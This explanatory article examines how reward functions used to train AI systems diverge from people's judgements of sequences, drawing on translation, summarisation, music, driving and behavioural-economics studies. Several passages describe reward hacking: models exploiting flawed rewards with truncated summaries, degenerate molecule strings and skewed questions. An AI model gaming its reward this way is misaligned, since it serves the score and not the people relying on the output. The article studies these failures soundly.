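# The gap between reward functions and how people judge the quality of a sequence

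## What is a reward function, and what is it meant to stand for?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. Its designers give it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does, and training adjusts the system to make that number as large as possible. The number stands in for something people want, such as a tidy office or a useful answer from a chatbot. Often they want a sequence, which is an ordered series of steps, such as the words of a text, the notes of a melody or the movements of a robot. People tend to judge a sequence as a whole, and their judgement may not match the number.

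### States, actions and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent, the learner and decision-maker, interacts with its environment over a series of time steps. At each step it receives a description of its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the trajectory, and the agent tries to maximize the expected return. Engineers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that earlier rewards count more.

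One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It earns +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A run with five cans and one rescue therefore has a return of 2, the same as a run with two cans and no rescue. The reward function scores these runs equally, but the people in the office may think one is better than the other.

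Sutton and Barto build on the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They add the condition that the rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". For example, they say a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

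Designers can attach the reward to each step or to the whole sequence. With a language model, they can treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. More commonly, they treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classical reinforcement learning often has a reward at every step, while training on human feedback usually gives one reward for the full response and applies no discount. A whole-sequence reward can in principle depend on anything in the text, including whether the last line of a poem answers the first, but it provides very little information about which words earned the score. Rewards for single steps provide more, but someone has to decide how much of the quality of the whole belongs to each part.

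### Explicit rewards, implicit evaluation and reward models

An explicit reward is one that people have written down as a formula, a program or a list of criteria. Examples include the chess reward, a check of a mathematical answer against a known solution, and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that a second language model applies to each response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on training language models with faulty rewards, describes the last two and counts choosing what to reward, and by how much, among the field's central difficulties. Designers still face that choice when correctness can be checked, because they may also care about style or length.

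Implicit evaluation is a person's overall judgement of a sequence, made without applying stated criteria. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two chatbots in February 2025. A reader can pick a favourite, but there is no factually correct choice, unlike with the question of who is president of the United States. For music, *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of a piece, which is how desirable a listener finds it, from the listener's value criteria, the hidden rules that make some musical attributes desirable. A listener can rank four melodies without being able to state the rules behind the ranking.

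A reward model is an attempt to turn implicit evaluations into numbers. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single score, and engineers train it on human judgements to predict which sequence people will prefer. These judgements are usually comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one from scratch. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) adopts the name "reward model" because it describes how engineers use these models, as a target for optimisation, without claiming that they represent human values accurately.

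### From comparisons to scores

To get from "people preferred A to B" to a score for each, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each item a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

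$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so it predicts that A wins 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give exactly the same prediction. Only differences matter, Lambert points out, so a score in isolation means nothing. Fitting a reward model amounts to searching for scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

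Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap in points between two players represents each one's chance of winning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The formula is a convenience, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it deliberately minimal and adds that it is not a claim that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve.

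### An invented example: the padded answer

Suppose a ferry company trains a chatbot, and a passenger asks whether the evening boat takes bicycles. (The example and its numbers are invented.) An explicit reward function gives the chatbot 1 point for each fact in its answer and subtracts 0.2 points per sentence to discourage rambling. One answer says in two sentences that bicycles are allowed, the fare is £4, and cyclists board twenty minutes early. The other gives the same three facts plus five more, about the café, the age of the ship and so on, in ten sentences.

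| Answer | Facts | Sentences | Reward, charge of 0.2 | Reward, charge of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Padded | 8 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Eight readers in ten prefer the crisp answer, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 1.4 points in its favour. The formula instead gives the padded answer a score 3.4 points higher. If the formula's outputs were Bradley-Terry scores, 97% of readers would be expected to choose the padded answer.

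Raising the penalty above 0.625 points per sentence puts the crisp answer first, as the last column shows. But another passenger asks how to bring a car, a dog and a wheelchair across, and needs eight facts in ten sentences. A reply with three facts in two sentences is useless to this passenger, yet the counts are the same as before, so a penalty of 0.7 ranks the useless reply first. No choice of weights gets both cases right, because the formula uses only the number of facts and the number of sentences, while readers' judgements depend on what the passenger needed to know.

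### The premise, stated exactly

A definition from Christiano and colleagues makes precise the claim that a reward function does not fully reflect how people judge a sequence. They call a person's preferences "generated by" a reward function if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. If the reward function scores the whole sequence at once, that single score replaces the total. The claim is then that the reward function in use does not generate people's preferences, because for some pairs of sequences it favours one and people favour the other.

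A reward function can rank most pairs of sequences correctly and still differ from how people judge them. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and the reward models of the preceding years at roughly 60 to 75%. Model errors explain only part of the remaining disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that two reasonable raters can disagree about the same pair. No single ranking could therefore match everybody, so "how people judge" has to mean either one person's judgement or a group's pooled judgement.

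*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. If a bad output scores above the output that is truly best, maximising the reward can lead to the bad one. A bad output with a middling score can cause a less familiar problem by stalling training around similar outputs. Other errors can help training, as the title indicates. Because an error's effect depends on which outputs are misscored and how, a count of wrongly ordered pairs is a poor guide to how much harm a reward will do.

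### Five ways the premise can be true

A reward function may fail to match what people value for several reasons. It may have the wrong form; people may be unable to say what they judge by; the learner may infer their judgement wrongly; optimisation may exploit small errors in the reward; or the judgement may not be what people value on reflection. Any of these problems could lead a padded answer to score higher than a concise one. Distinguishing them matters because fixing one often does nothing to fix another.

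A reward has the wrong form when no setting of its numbers could reproduce the judgement, as with the ferry formula. More generally, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a Markov reward cannot express preferences about how things unfold over time, because it depends only on the current state and action. Giving each item a single score is also restrictive, since it forces all the items into one order from worst to best. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. Fang and colleagues describe the loss by counting free parameters. A full table of preferences among n items has n(n−1)/2, while the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item one score, has n−1. For ten items, that is 45 against 9. Tan and colleagues also doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values, except in narrow tasks where the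 person is willing to trade everything off on one scale.

People cannot state everything they judge by, which limits any reward they have to write down. The ferry company may have asked its readers what makes a good answer, heard "complete and brief", and coded exactly that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a full specification as infeasible because human preferences are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases implicit. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as accepted papers and upvoted stories, to compare programs and written criteria with a model trained directly on the texts. The trained model predicted the judgements better in every field studied. Written criteria and programs recovered at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism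 and law, and the shortfall was largest in peer review and creative writing. The paper rules out several other explanations for the shortfall but does not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. In music, *MusicRL* (2024) specified rewards for audio quality and for fit with the text prompt, and found that these two qualities accounted for only part of what listeners liked.

Wrong inference is a problem of evidence. Suppose the ferry company replaces its formula with a reward model trained on comparisons, but the correct answers in its data happen to be long and the wrong ones short. A model that rewards length fits these comparisons as well as one that rewards correctness. Hidaka and colleagues could check for this kind of error because each of their simulated raters followed a known rule, such as "keep every note within this octave". A language model composed pieces, received only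 rankings as feedback, and periodically wrote a description of the rule it had inferred. For some rules, the music improved even though the model had not identified why the rater preferred it. When the researchers used the written descriptions and ranking histories to predict preferences on unfamiliar pieces, the predictions stayed near chance.

Optimisation can turn a nearly correct reward into a bad one, because training favours whatever scores highest, including outputs that score well only because of an error in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as αq + (1−α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the preference data, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Suppose α = 0.8 and s is length (these numbers are again invented). A crisp answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1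 scores 0.74. A padded one with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76, so it ranks higher even though q carries four fifths of the weight. The same reward would rank ordinary answers of similar length almost perfectly. When further training raises the reward while real quality falls, researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The remaining possibility is that a reward reproduces people's judgements exactly, but the judgements are ones they would take back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues give a reason to expect this, which is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a quick choice need not match the one they would reach after thinking it over. A hurried rater at the ferry company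 might well choose the padded answer because it looks thorough, but want the concise one as a passenger with five minutes to spare. Collecting more comparisons from the same hurried raters would only fit the reward more closely to their preference for padding.

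## What happens when people write the reward by hand?

Before reward models trained on human comparisons became common, engineers mostly wrote rewards themselves. For translation and summarisation, they borrowed scores that researchers already used to compare systems. They gave points for following textbook rules in music, and for events such as reaching the destination in robots and cars. Training usually raised the score, but people did not always like the results better.

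### Counting matching words

Careful human ratings of translations are slow and expensive, so translation researchers have long relied on automatic scores. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output with a reference, a person's translation of the same text. BLEU counts how many of the output's n-grams (here, runs of one to four consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a related family of scores for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference summary the output recovers. One member, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

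Researchers began using these scores as rewards because of a weakness in ordinary training, which teaches a translation model to predict the next word of a human translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) points out that this training includes no wrong translations, so the model never learns that some wrong translations are better than others. The paper also notes that the training objective differs from the score researchers use to judge the finished system. With reinforcement learning, the model produces whole translations and receives a score for each one. This works even when the score is a count of matching words, which gives ordinary training no gradient.

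BLEU was designed to score whole collections of sentences and works poorly on single ones, so Wu and colleagues used a close relative, GLEU, as their reward. GLEU computes the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, then takes the smaller. The n-grams are sequences of one to four words, so an invented reference such as "the evening boat takes bicycles" contains 14 of them.

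| Output | Matching n-grams | N-grams in output | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the evening boat refuses bicycles | 7 | 14 | 0.50 |
| bikes are allowed on the evening boat | 6 | 22 | 0.27 |

The output that says the opposite of the reference scores nearly twice as high as the correct paraphrase. Such scoring errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU can be useful for comparing a weak system with a strong one. But a reward has to rank translations of the same sentence, where these errors matter much more.

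### Google's translation system

Wu and colleagues first trained their network with the ordinary objective on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences, then trained it further on a mixture of that objective and the GLEU reward. The average BLEU score of a single model rose from 38.95 to 39.92. The extra training did not help on English to German, where BLEU went from 24.67 to 24.60.

The human evaluation used a system that combined eight French models. The extra training raised this system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, a record at the time. Raters fluent in both languages then scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The average rating was 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after. Human translations of the same sentences averaged 4.82, so the system's ratings had room to improve.

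Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The sample of 500 sentences may have been too small, the gain of 0.81 BLEU points may have been too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. Their results provide a rough check on the first two. An older, phrase-based system scored 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 with the raters. Before BLEU training, the neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 to the ratings. It is unclear whether 500 sentences are enough to detect a difference of that size, so the experiment is weak evidence that BLEU training had no effect, and no evidence that it did harm.

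The result still cast enough doubt on whether the extra step improved translations or only BLEU that Wu and colleagues left the step out of their experiments on Google's production data. Without it, their system made about 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based one.

### Rules for melodies

Music has no equivalent of a reference translation, but it does have textbooks. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, started with a small network that had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and it repeated the same note far too often. They turned advice from a text on melodic composition into a reward. The rules favoured melodies that:

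- stay in key and start on the tonic, the home note of the key;
- resolve their leaps and prefer harmonious intervals;
- play short figures called motifs and repeat them;
- have a single highest and a single lowest note;
- avoid repeating a note excessively or closely echoing themselves a beat or two later.

The rewards varied widely in size. The new network lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note but gained only 3, at the end of the melody, for a unique highest or lowest note. The reward also included a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for moving away from the original network's note probabilities, so that the new network kept most of what it had learned from real songs. The table compares 100,000 melodies from the original network with 100,000 from one of the three versions that Jaques and colleagues trained.

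| Property | Original | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Notes that belong to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% |

The network closely followed the rules that affected its reward most, but got worse at the rule about the highest note, which affected it little. Jaques and colleagues then tested whether the melodies were also more pleasant by asking workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two melodies they preferred. They collected 192 ratings, and each network's melodies appeared in 92 of the comparisons. Listeners rated all three rule-trained versions significantly above the original (p < 0.001). They also preferred two of these versions to the third,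 which tended to produce chaotic melodies with repeated notes.

The reward helped even though the researchers who wrote it considered it an incomplete measure of success. They say that no known reward function can fully capture the beauty of music, and that their rules can only guide the network towards traditional structure. They also say the network's melodies fall well short of what human composers write.

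I would not read the result as a success for the rules alone, and the details suggest why.

The original network was easy to improve on, since nearly two thirds of its notes were part of excessive repetitions, which any listener can hear and a simple rule can catch. Most of what made the output sound like music came from the songs. When Jaques and colleagues trained a network on the rules without the KL penalty, the original network gave its choices about the same probability as random picks from the 38 available actions. They did not include that network in the listener study. They also chose the balance between rules and songs by ear, a human judgement that no rule could have supplied.

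The same method needed more fixes when the researchers applied it to strings of letters that encode drug-like molecules. The network learned to score well by producing the one-letter string "N" or an endless chain of carbon atoms, and they had to add penalties for both. In music, later developers kept some designed rewards but stopped relying on them alone. MusicRL, for example, added a reward model trained on listeners' choices.

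### Summaries and the move to learned rewards

Summarisation gave a clearer case of harm. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 38.30 with ordinary training to 41.16 with the ROUGE-L reward. Human evaluators scored 100 summaries from each model for readability, from 1 to 10. The average fell from 6.76 to 4.18, partly because the ROUGE-trained model tended to end its summaries with short, cut-off sentences. A cut-off sentence can still contain the right words, so it hardly lowers the ROUGE score.

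Paulus and colleagues kept ROUGE but combined it with next-word prediction. The model trained on this mixture scored 7.04 for readability, slightly better than with ordinary training, and 39.87 on ROUGE-1. As with the melodies, the designed reward helped when something learned from human examples constrained it.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected tens of thousands of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on them instead of designing a reward by hand. To compare the reward model with ROUGE, they had a summarization model write many summaries of each post, selected the top-scoring summary under each measure, and asked people to judge the selected summaries. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen with ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen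 with the reward model.

They also measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one their human labellers preferred. This happened about 57% of the time for summaries from a model without feedback training, and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, for summaries from the models trained with human feedback. Part of the reason is that ROUGE measures resemblance to a human-written reference, so it can't rate a summary above the reference, even though people preferred the best feedback-trained summaries to the references.

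### Would a better metric have been enough?

One reply is that BLEU and ROUGE are crude, and a better automatic score would have worked. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this reply. It kept BLEU but used references that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as possible. Human translators tend to stick closely to the wording and order of the source, a habit known as translationese, and BLEU gives higher scores to systems that do the same.

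They then rebuilt the winning English-to-German system from a 2019 competition, step by step, in two versions. For one version they kept whatever raised BLEU on ordinary references, and for the other whatever raised it on the paraphrased ones. For example, combining several models raised the ordinary score but lowered the paraphrased one, so only the first version included it. Professional linguists judged both systems on 1,000 sentences.

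| Measure | Tuned on ordinary references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ordinary references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating (0 to 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A team that looked only at ordinary BLEU would have rejected the better system. The study is good evidence that references matter, but Freitag and colleagues used the score to choose between a few designs and did not train a model to maximise it. Training searches far more widely for outputs that score well, so a score that works for choosing designs may still fail as a reward.

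Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, did train on a better score, BLEURT. BLEURT is a language model that other researchers had tuned on human ratings of translations, so it is close to a reward model. BLEURT scores rose by between 11% and 80% in all four language pairs. BLEU fell in three of the four, including a drop from 28.81 to 20.75 on Japanese to English.

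Human judges saw much smaller changes. Mechanical Turk workers compared 50 translations per pair of models in each of three languages. The BLEURT-trained models kept the meaning better than the originals in 24% of comparisons and worse in 22%, a difference of about three sentences. On fluency, they won 21% and lost 21%. On coverage, or how much of the source survives in the translation, they won 23% and lost 17%. Models trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did at least as well against the originals, winning 26% and losing 16% on meaning, but they did slightly worse than the BLEURT-trained models in direct comparison.

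Shu and colleagues conclude that optimising the right metric brings real improvement. When they looked closely at 40 translations on which BLEURT and BLEU strongly disagreed, they judged 25 better than the original model's version and only 5 worse, which supports their conclusion. They also found that changing only a basketball player's surname could change the BLEURT score a lot. On this evidence, a learned metric avoids the damage that ROUGE did to summaries, but the gains people notice are much smaller than the gains in the score.

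Designers can also split quality into parts and write a reward for each. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) did this for a system that reads a document and writes a question about it. They built rewards for fluency, relevance to the document, and answerability, which they measured by how confidently a question-answering model could locate an answer. Workers rated questions about 200 documents.

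Training on the answerability reward cut the share of questions that people found answerable from 0.67 to 0.46. The question-answering model assigned high confidence to questions that asked for a year, so the share of questions beginning "what year" or similar rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. BLEU rose slightly and so did not reflect the drop in answerability. The relevance reward, by contrast, improved relevance, answerability and fluency, and it raised fluency more than the fluency reward did.

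Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each reward tracked human ratings, and they recommend checking this before training. The ROUGE figures from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that designers should also check afterwards, because agreement can fall as the outputs change.

### Rewards for driving

Designers of driving rewards have to decide what counts and by how much, because a car has no reference text to imitate. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) list some of what designers must combine into one number: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' comfort and the effects on everyone nearby. They found no research on how to measure whether one reward function serves the people affected better than another.

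They examined the rewards in 19 published papers and applied eight sanity checks where they had enough information. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed each of the first three checks. Another check looks for reward shaping, which means adding points for behaviour the designer thinks will help, rather than for results people want. Rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces is the same mistake. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, with rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Shaping can speed up learning, and some forms of it provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but careless shaping can give the highest score to a worse way of driving.

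Another check is to compare pairs of trips. If people agree that one trip is better, it should get the higher reward. The last of the three checks is to work out how much crash risk the reward tolerates. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash (the numbers are invented). If the car crashes with probability p, the expected reward for driving is (1 − p) − 10p, which is above zero whenever p is below 1/11. A penalty of 10 may look severe, but driving still has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in twelve. To limit the tolerance to one crash in a million trips, the penalty would have to be about a million points.

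### How well do experts and beginners do?

The driving survey covers finished rewards, but in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched people write them. They recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score was the number of steps out of 200 on which it was not hungry.

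The participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise was a correct answer, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

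The main cause was the habit of rating how good each situation was in itself, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. This is a reasonable ranking of the situations, but it fails as a reward because the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step without risking the penalties for thirst.

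Trial and error did not reliably catch such mistakes, and it also led people to fit their rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A designer who watches an agent improve therefore learns that the reward suits that particular learner, but not whether it describes the task.

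Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, set a similar task for people without AI expertise. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to specify the behaviour in two ways, by ticking the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and by assigning points to combinations of facts and actions (a reward). The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right, but the first results showed the opposite, so they ran two follow-ups to find out why.

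| Version of the study | Participants | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 82% | 53% |
| Videos also show when facts become false | 5 | 27% | 33% |
| Suitcase task only, points for facts without actions | 15 | 33% | 33% |

In the main study, people often listed things that happened along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, as part of the goal. That made the goal impossible, since the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. Clearer videos removed most of these errors, so the 82% probably reflects the presentation more than goals themselves. Still, about a third of the rewards were wrong in both follow-ups, in tasks with only six or seven facts and no randomness. Participants also took longer to write rewards, 149 seconds on average against 82, and found them more demanding.

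The 53% error rate for rewards matches the figure for experts, but the tasks were too different to conclude that beginners do as well. A separate group of 15 people were shown a reward and three videos, and they picked the matching behaviour 91% of the time. Recognising the right behaviour seems to be easier than writing numbers that lead to it, which is also the practical reason to ask people to compare examples.

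*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes these failures formally. A person expects the machine to reach certain states and avoid others, and picks a reward that they believe will lead to this. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy for it violates an expectation. This can happen because the person did not foresee what the optimal policy would be, as with the agent that never stopped drinking, or was mistaken about the task itself.

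In the second case, there may be no reward that both works and looks right to the person writing it. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state, and a supervisor who has confused the two. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the machine to the unsafe state. Their proposed method therefore uses the written reward as evidence of which states the person wants the machine to reach or avoid, instead of searching for better numbers, and asks the person about the states that remain unclear.

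## Do people judge a sequence as the sum of its parts?

The agent that kept drinking and never ate could score well because each step at the water earned the same reward, however long it had gone hungry. Learned rewards often work in a similar way. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network predicts a reward for every step of a clip and then combines them into a score for the whole clip. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) states that summing assumes people assess each step independently and then add up their assessments accurately, with equal weight on every step.

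Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption, though mostly on dinners, weekends and pain.

### Separability

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, write the general form of the assumption as

$$V(X) = \sum_{t} w_t\, u(x_t)$$

Here x_t is what happens in period t, u(x_t) is how good that is in itself, and w_t is the weight of the period. The formula is a plain sum if all weights equal 1, and the discounted return of reinforcement learning if the weights shrink by a constant factor each period. Some periods can count more than others, but what one period contributes can't depend on what happens in the rest. So if two sequences have the same outcome in some period, that outcome adds the same amount to both and can't affect which one people prefer. This property is called separability.

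### Two dinners and an unpleasant aunt

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one, and 86% preferred the French dinner. Of these students, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they chose the order of both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French dinner last.

No pair of weights fits both answers. Let F and G be the values of the two dinners, with F greater than G. Wanting the French dinner sooner when it stands alone means that w₁F > w₂F, so the first month has the larger weight. Putting it last in the pair means that

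$$w_1 G + w_2 F > w_1 F + w_2 G, \quad \text{or} \quad (w_2 - w_1)(F - G) > 0$$

and so the second month has the larger weight. Since 80% and 57% add up to 137%, at least 37% of these students must have given both answers.

Because the question about a single dinner leaves the other evening open, Loewenstein and Prelec replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home, which is what most people have on most nights anyway. They saw the same pattern, and just mentioning the ordinary evening changed the order people preferred.

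In another study, 48 visitors to a Chicago museum had to schedule two weekend trips, one to an irritating aunt who cooks horribly and one to former colleagues they liked.

| First trip | Second trip | Put the aunt first |
|---|---|---|
| This weekend | Next weekend | 43 (90%) |
| This weekend | In 26 weeks | 25 (52%) |
| In 26 weeks | In 27 weeks | 40 (83%) |

A person who puts the aunt first and the friends second gives the later weekend more weight. If they do this for every pair of consecutive weekends, the weights rise week by week, so week 26 outweighs this weekend. They should then also put the aunt first when the trips are six months apart, but 23 of the 48 people put the friends first. Only 5 and 8 people did so in the other two questions, where the gap was short, so at least 10 people put the aunt first at both short gaps and the friends first at the long one.

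Loewenstein and Prelec overstate the reversal by treating it as the typical pattern, since a bare majority still put the aunt first at the long gap. The contradiction also relies on the weights rising through the weeks in between, and nobody was asked about those weeks. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, add that people may just want to get the aunt over with, and might say so even if asked only about her. That is a good objection to using the example as proof of a special taste for sequences that improve, but it doesn't explain why the gap between the trips should matter so much.

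### Changing a part that both options share

A study of five Saturday dinners tests separability more directly. Fifty-one museum visitors chose whether to have a French dinner on the first Saturday or the third, eating at home on the others, and 88% chose the third. When Loewenstein and Prelec added a superb lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both options, 51% chose the first Saturday for the French dinner.

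In any weighted sum, the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options and cancels out. Yet at least 39% of the visitors changed their choice when it was added. The even split in the second question might mean that many people hardly cared, but in a weighted sum the difference between the options would have been as large as before. Loewenstein and Prelec explain the change by suggesting that people like to spread good things out. Without the lobster, the third Saturday is the middle of the period. With it, a French dinner on the third Saturday leaves no treat near the start and puts both towards the end.

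They then had 57 other visitors rate sequences of five weekends, each of them boring, moderately enjoyable or very enjoyable. Some pairs of sequences differed only in one weekend, which was boring in one sequence and very enjoyable in the other. Under separability, changing the same weekend in the same way across a set of sequences should not change their ranking. The ranking did change, and in 29 of 36 cases it changed in the direction expected from a preference for even spreading.

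### A model with improvement and spread

Loewenstein and Prelec's own model starts from the plain sum and adds two terms. For each period, it compares the value received so far with what a person would have received if the same total had arrived in equal portions:

$$d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i$$

A positive d_t means that the person has had less than an even share up to that point, so better things are still to come. The value of the sequence is

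$$V = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|$$

The middle term measures improvement, and a positive β means the person likes improvement. The last term measures how far the sequence departs from an even spread, and a negative σ means the person dislikes unevenness.

Take three weekends, with a value of 0 for dinner at home, 1 for the French dinner and 2 for the lobster. Let β be 0.1 and σ be −0.3, which are numbers picked for illustration. (The last deviation, d₃, is always zero.)

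| Sequence | d₁ | d₂ | Improvement | Unevenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −0.67 | −0.33 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Home, French, home | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| French, home, lobster | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Home, French, lobster | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

In the model, the French dinner is better on the second weekend if nothing follows it, but better on the first if the lobster dinner follows. This reproduces the reversal, which no weighted sum can do.

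To test the model, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 visitors to rate all 30 possible orders of the same five weekends from 1 to 10. One weekend was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. A plain sum gives every order the same score. The lowest average rating was 3.3, for an order that began with the best weekend and ended with the two boring ones. The highest was 7.3, for an order that alternated moderate and boring weekends and ended with the best. The instructions made everyone use both ends of the scale, but the averages would not be this far apart unless people also agreed on which orders were good.

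The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with each person's ratings. The average was 0.38 for a discounted sum that could give later weekends more weight than earlier ones, and only 0.08 for one that couldn't, which is the usual return in reinforcement learning.

The model produces the lobster reversal only if β is smaller than −σ. Loewenstein and Prelec expected most people to have a β larger than −σ, and 22 of the 52 raters fitted their expected pattern. The average estimates were 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ, and with those values the model puts the French dinner later in both cases. The model can therefore describe the reversal or a typical rater, but not both with the same parameter values, and the correlations don't show this weakness. The evidence against separability is stronger than the evidence for this model as a replacement.

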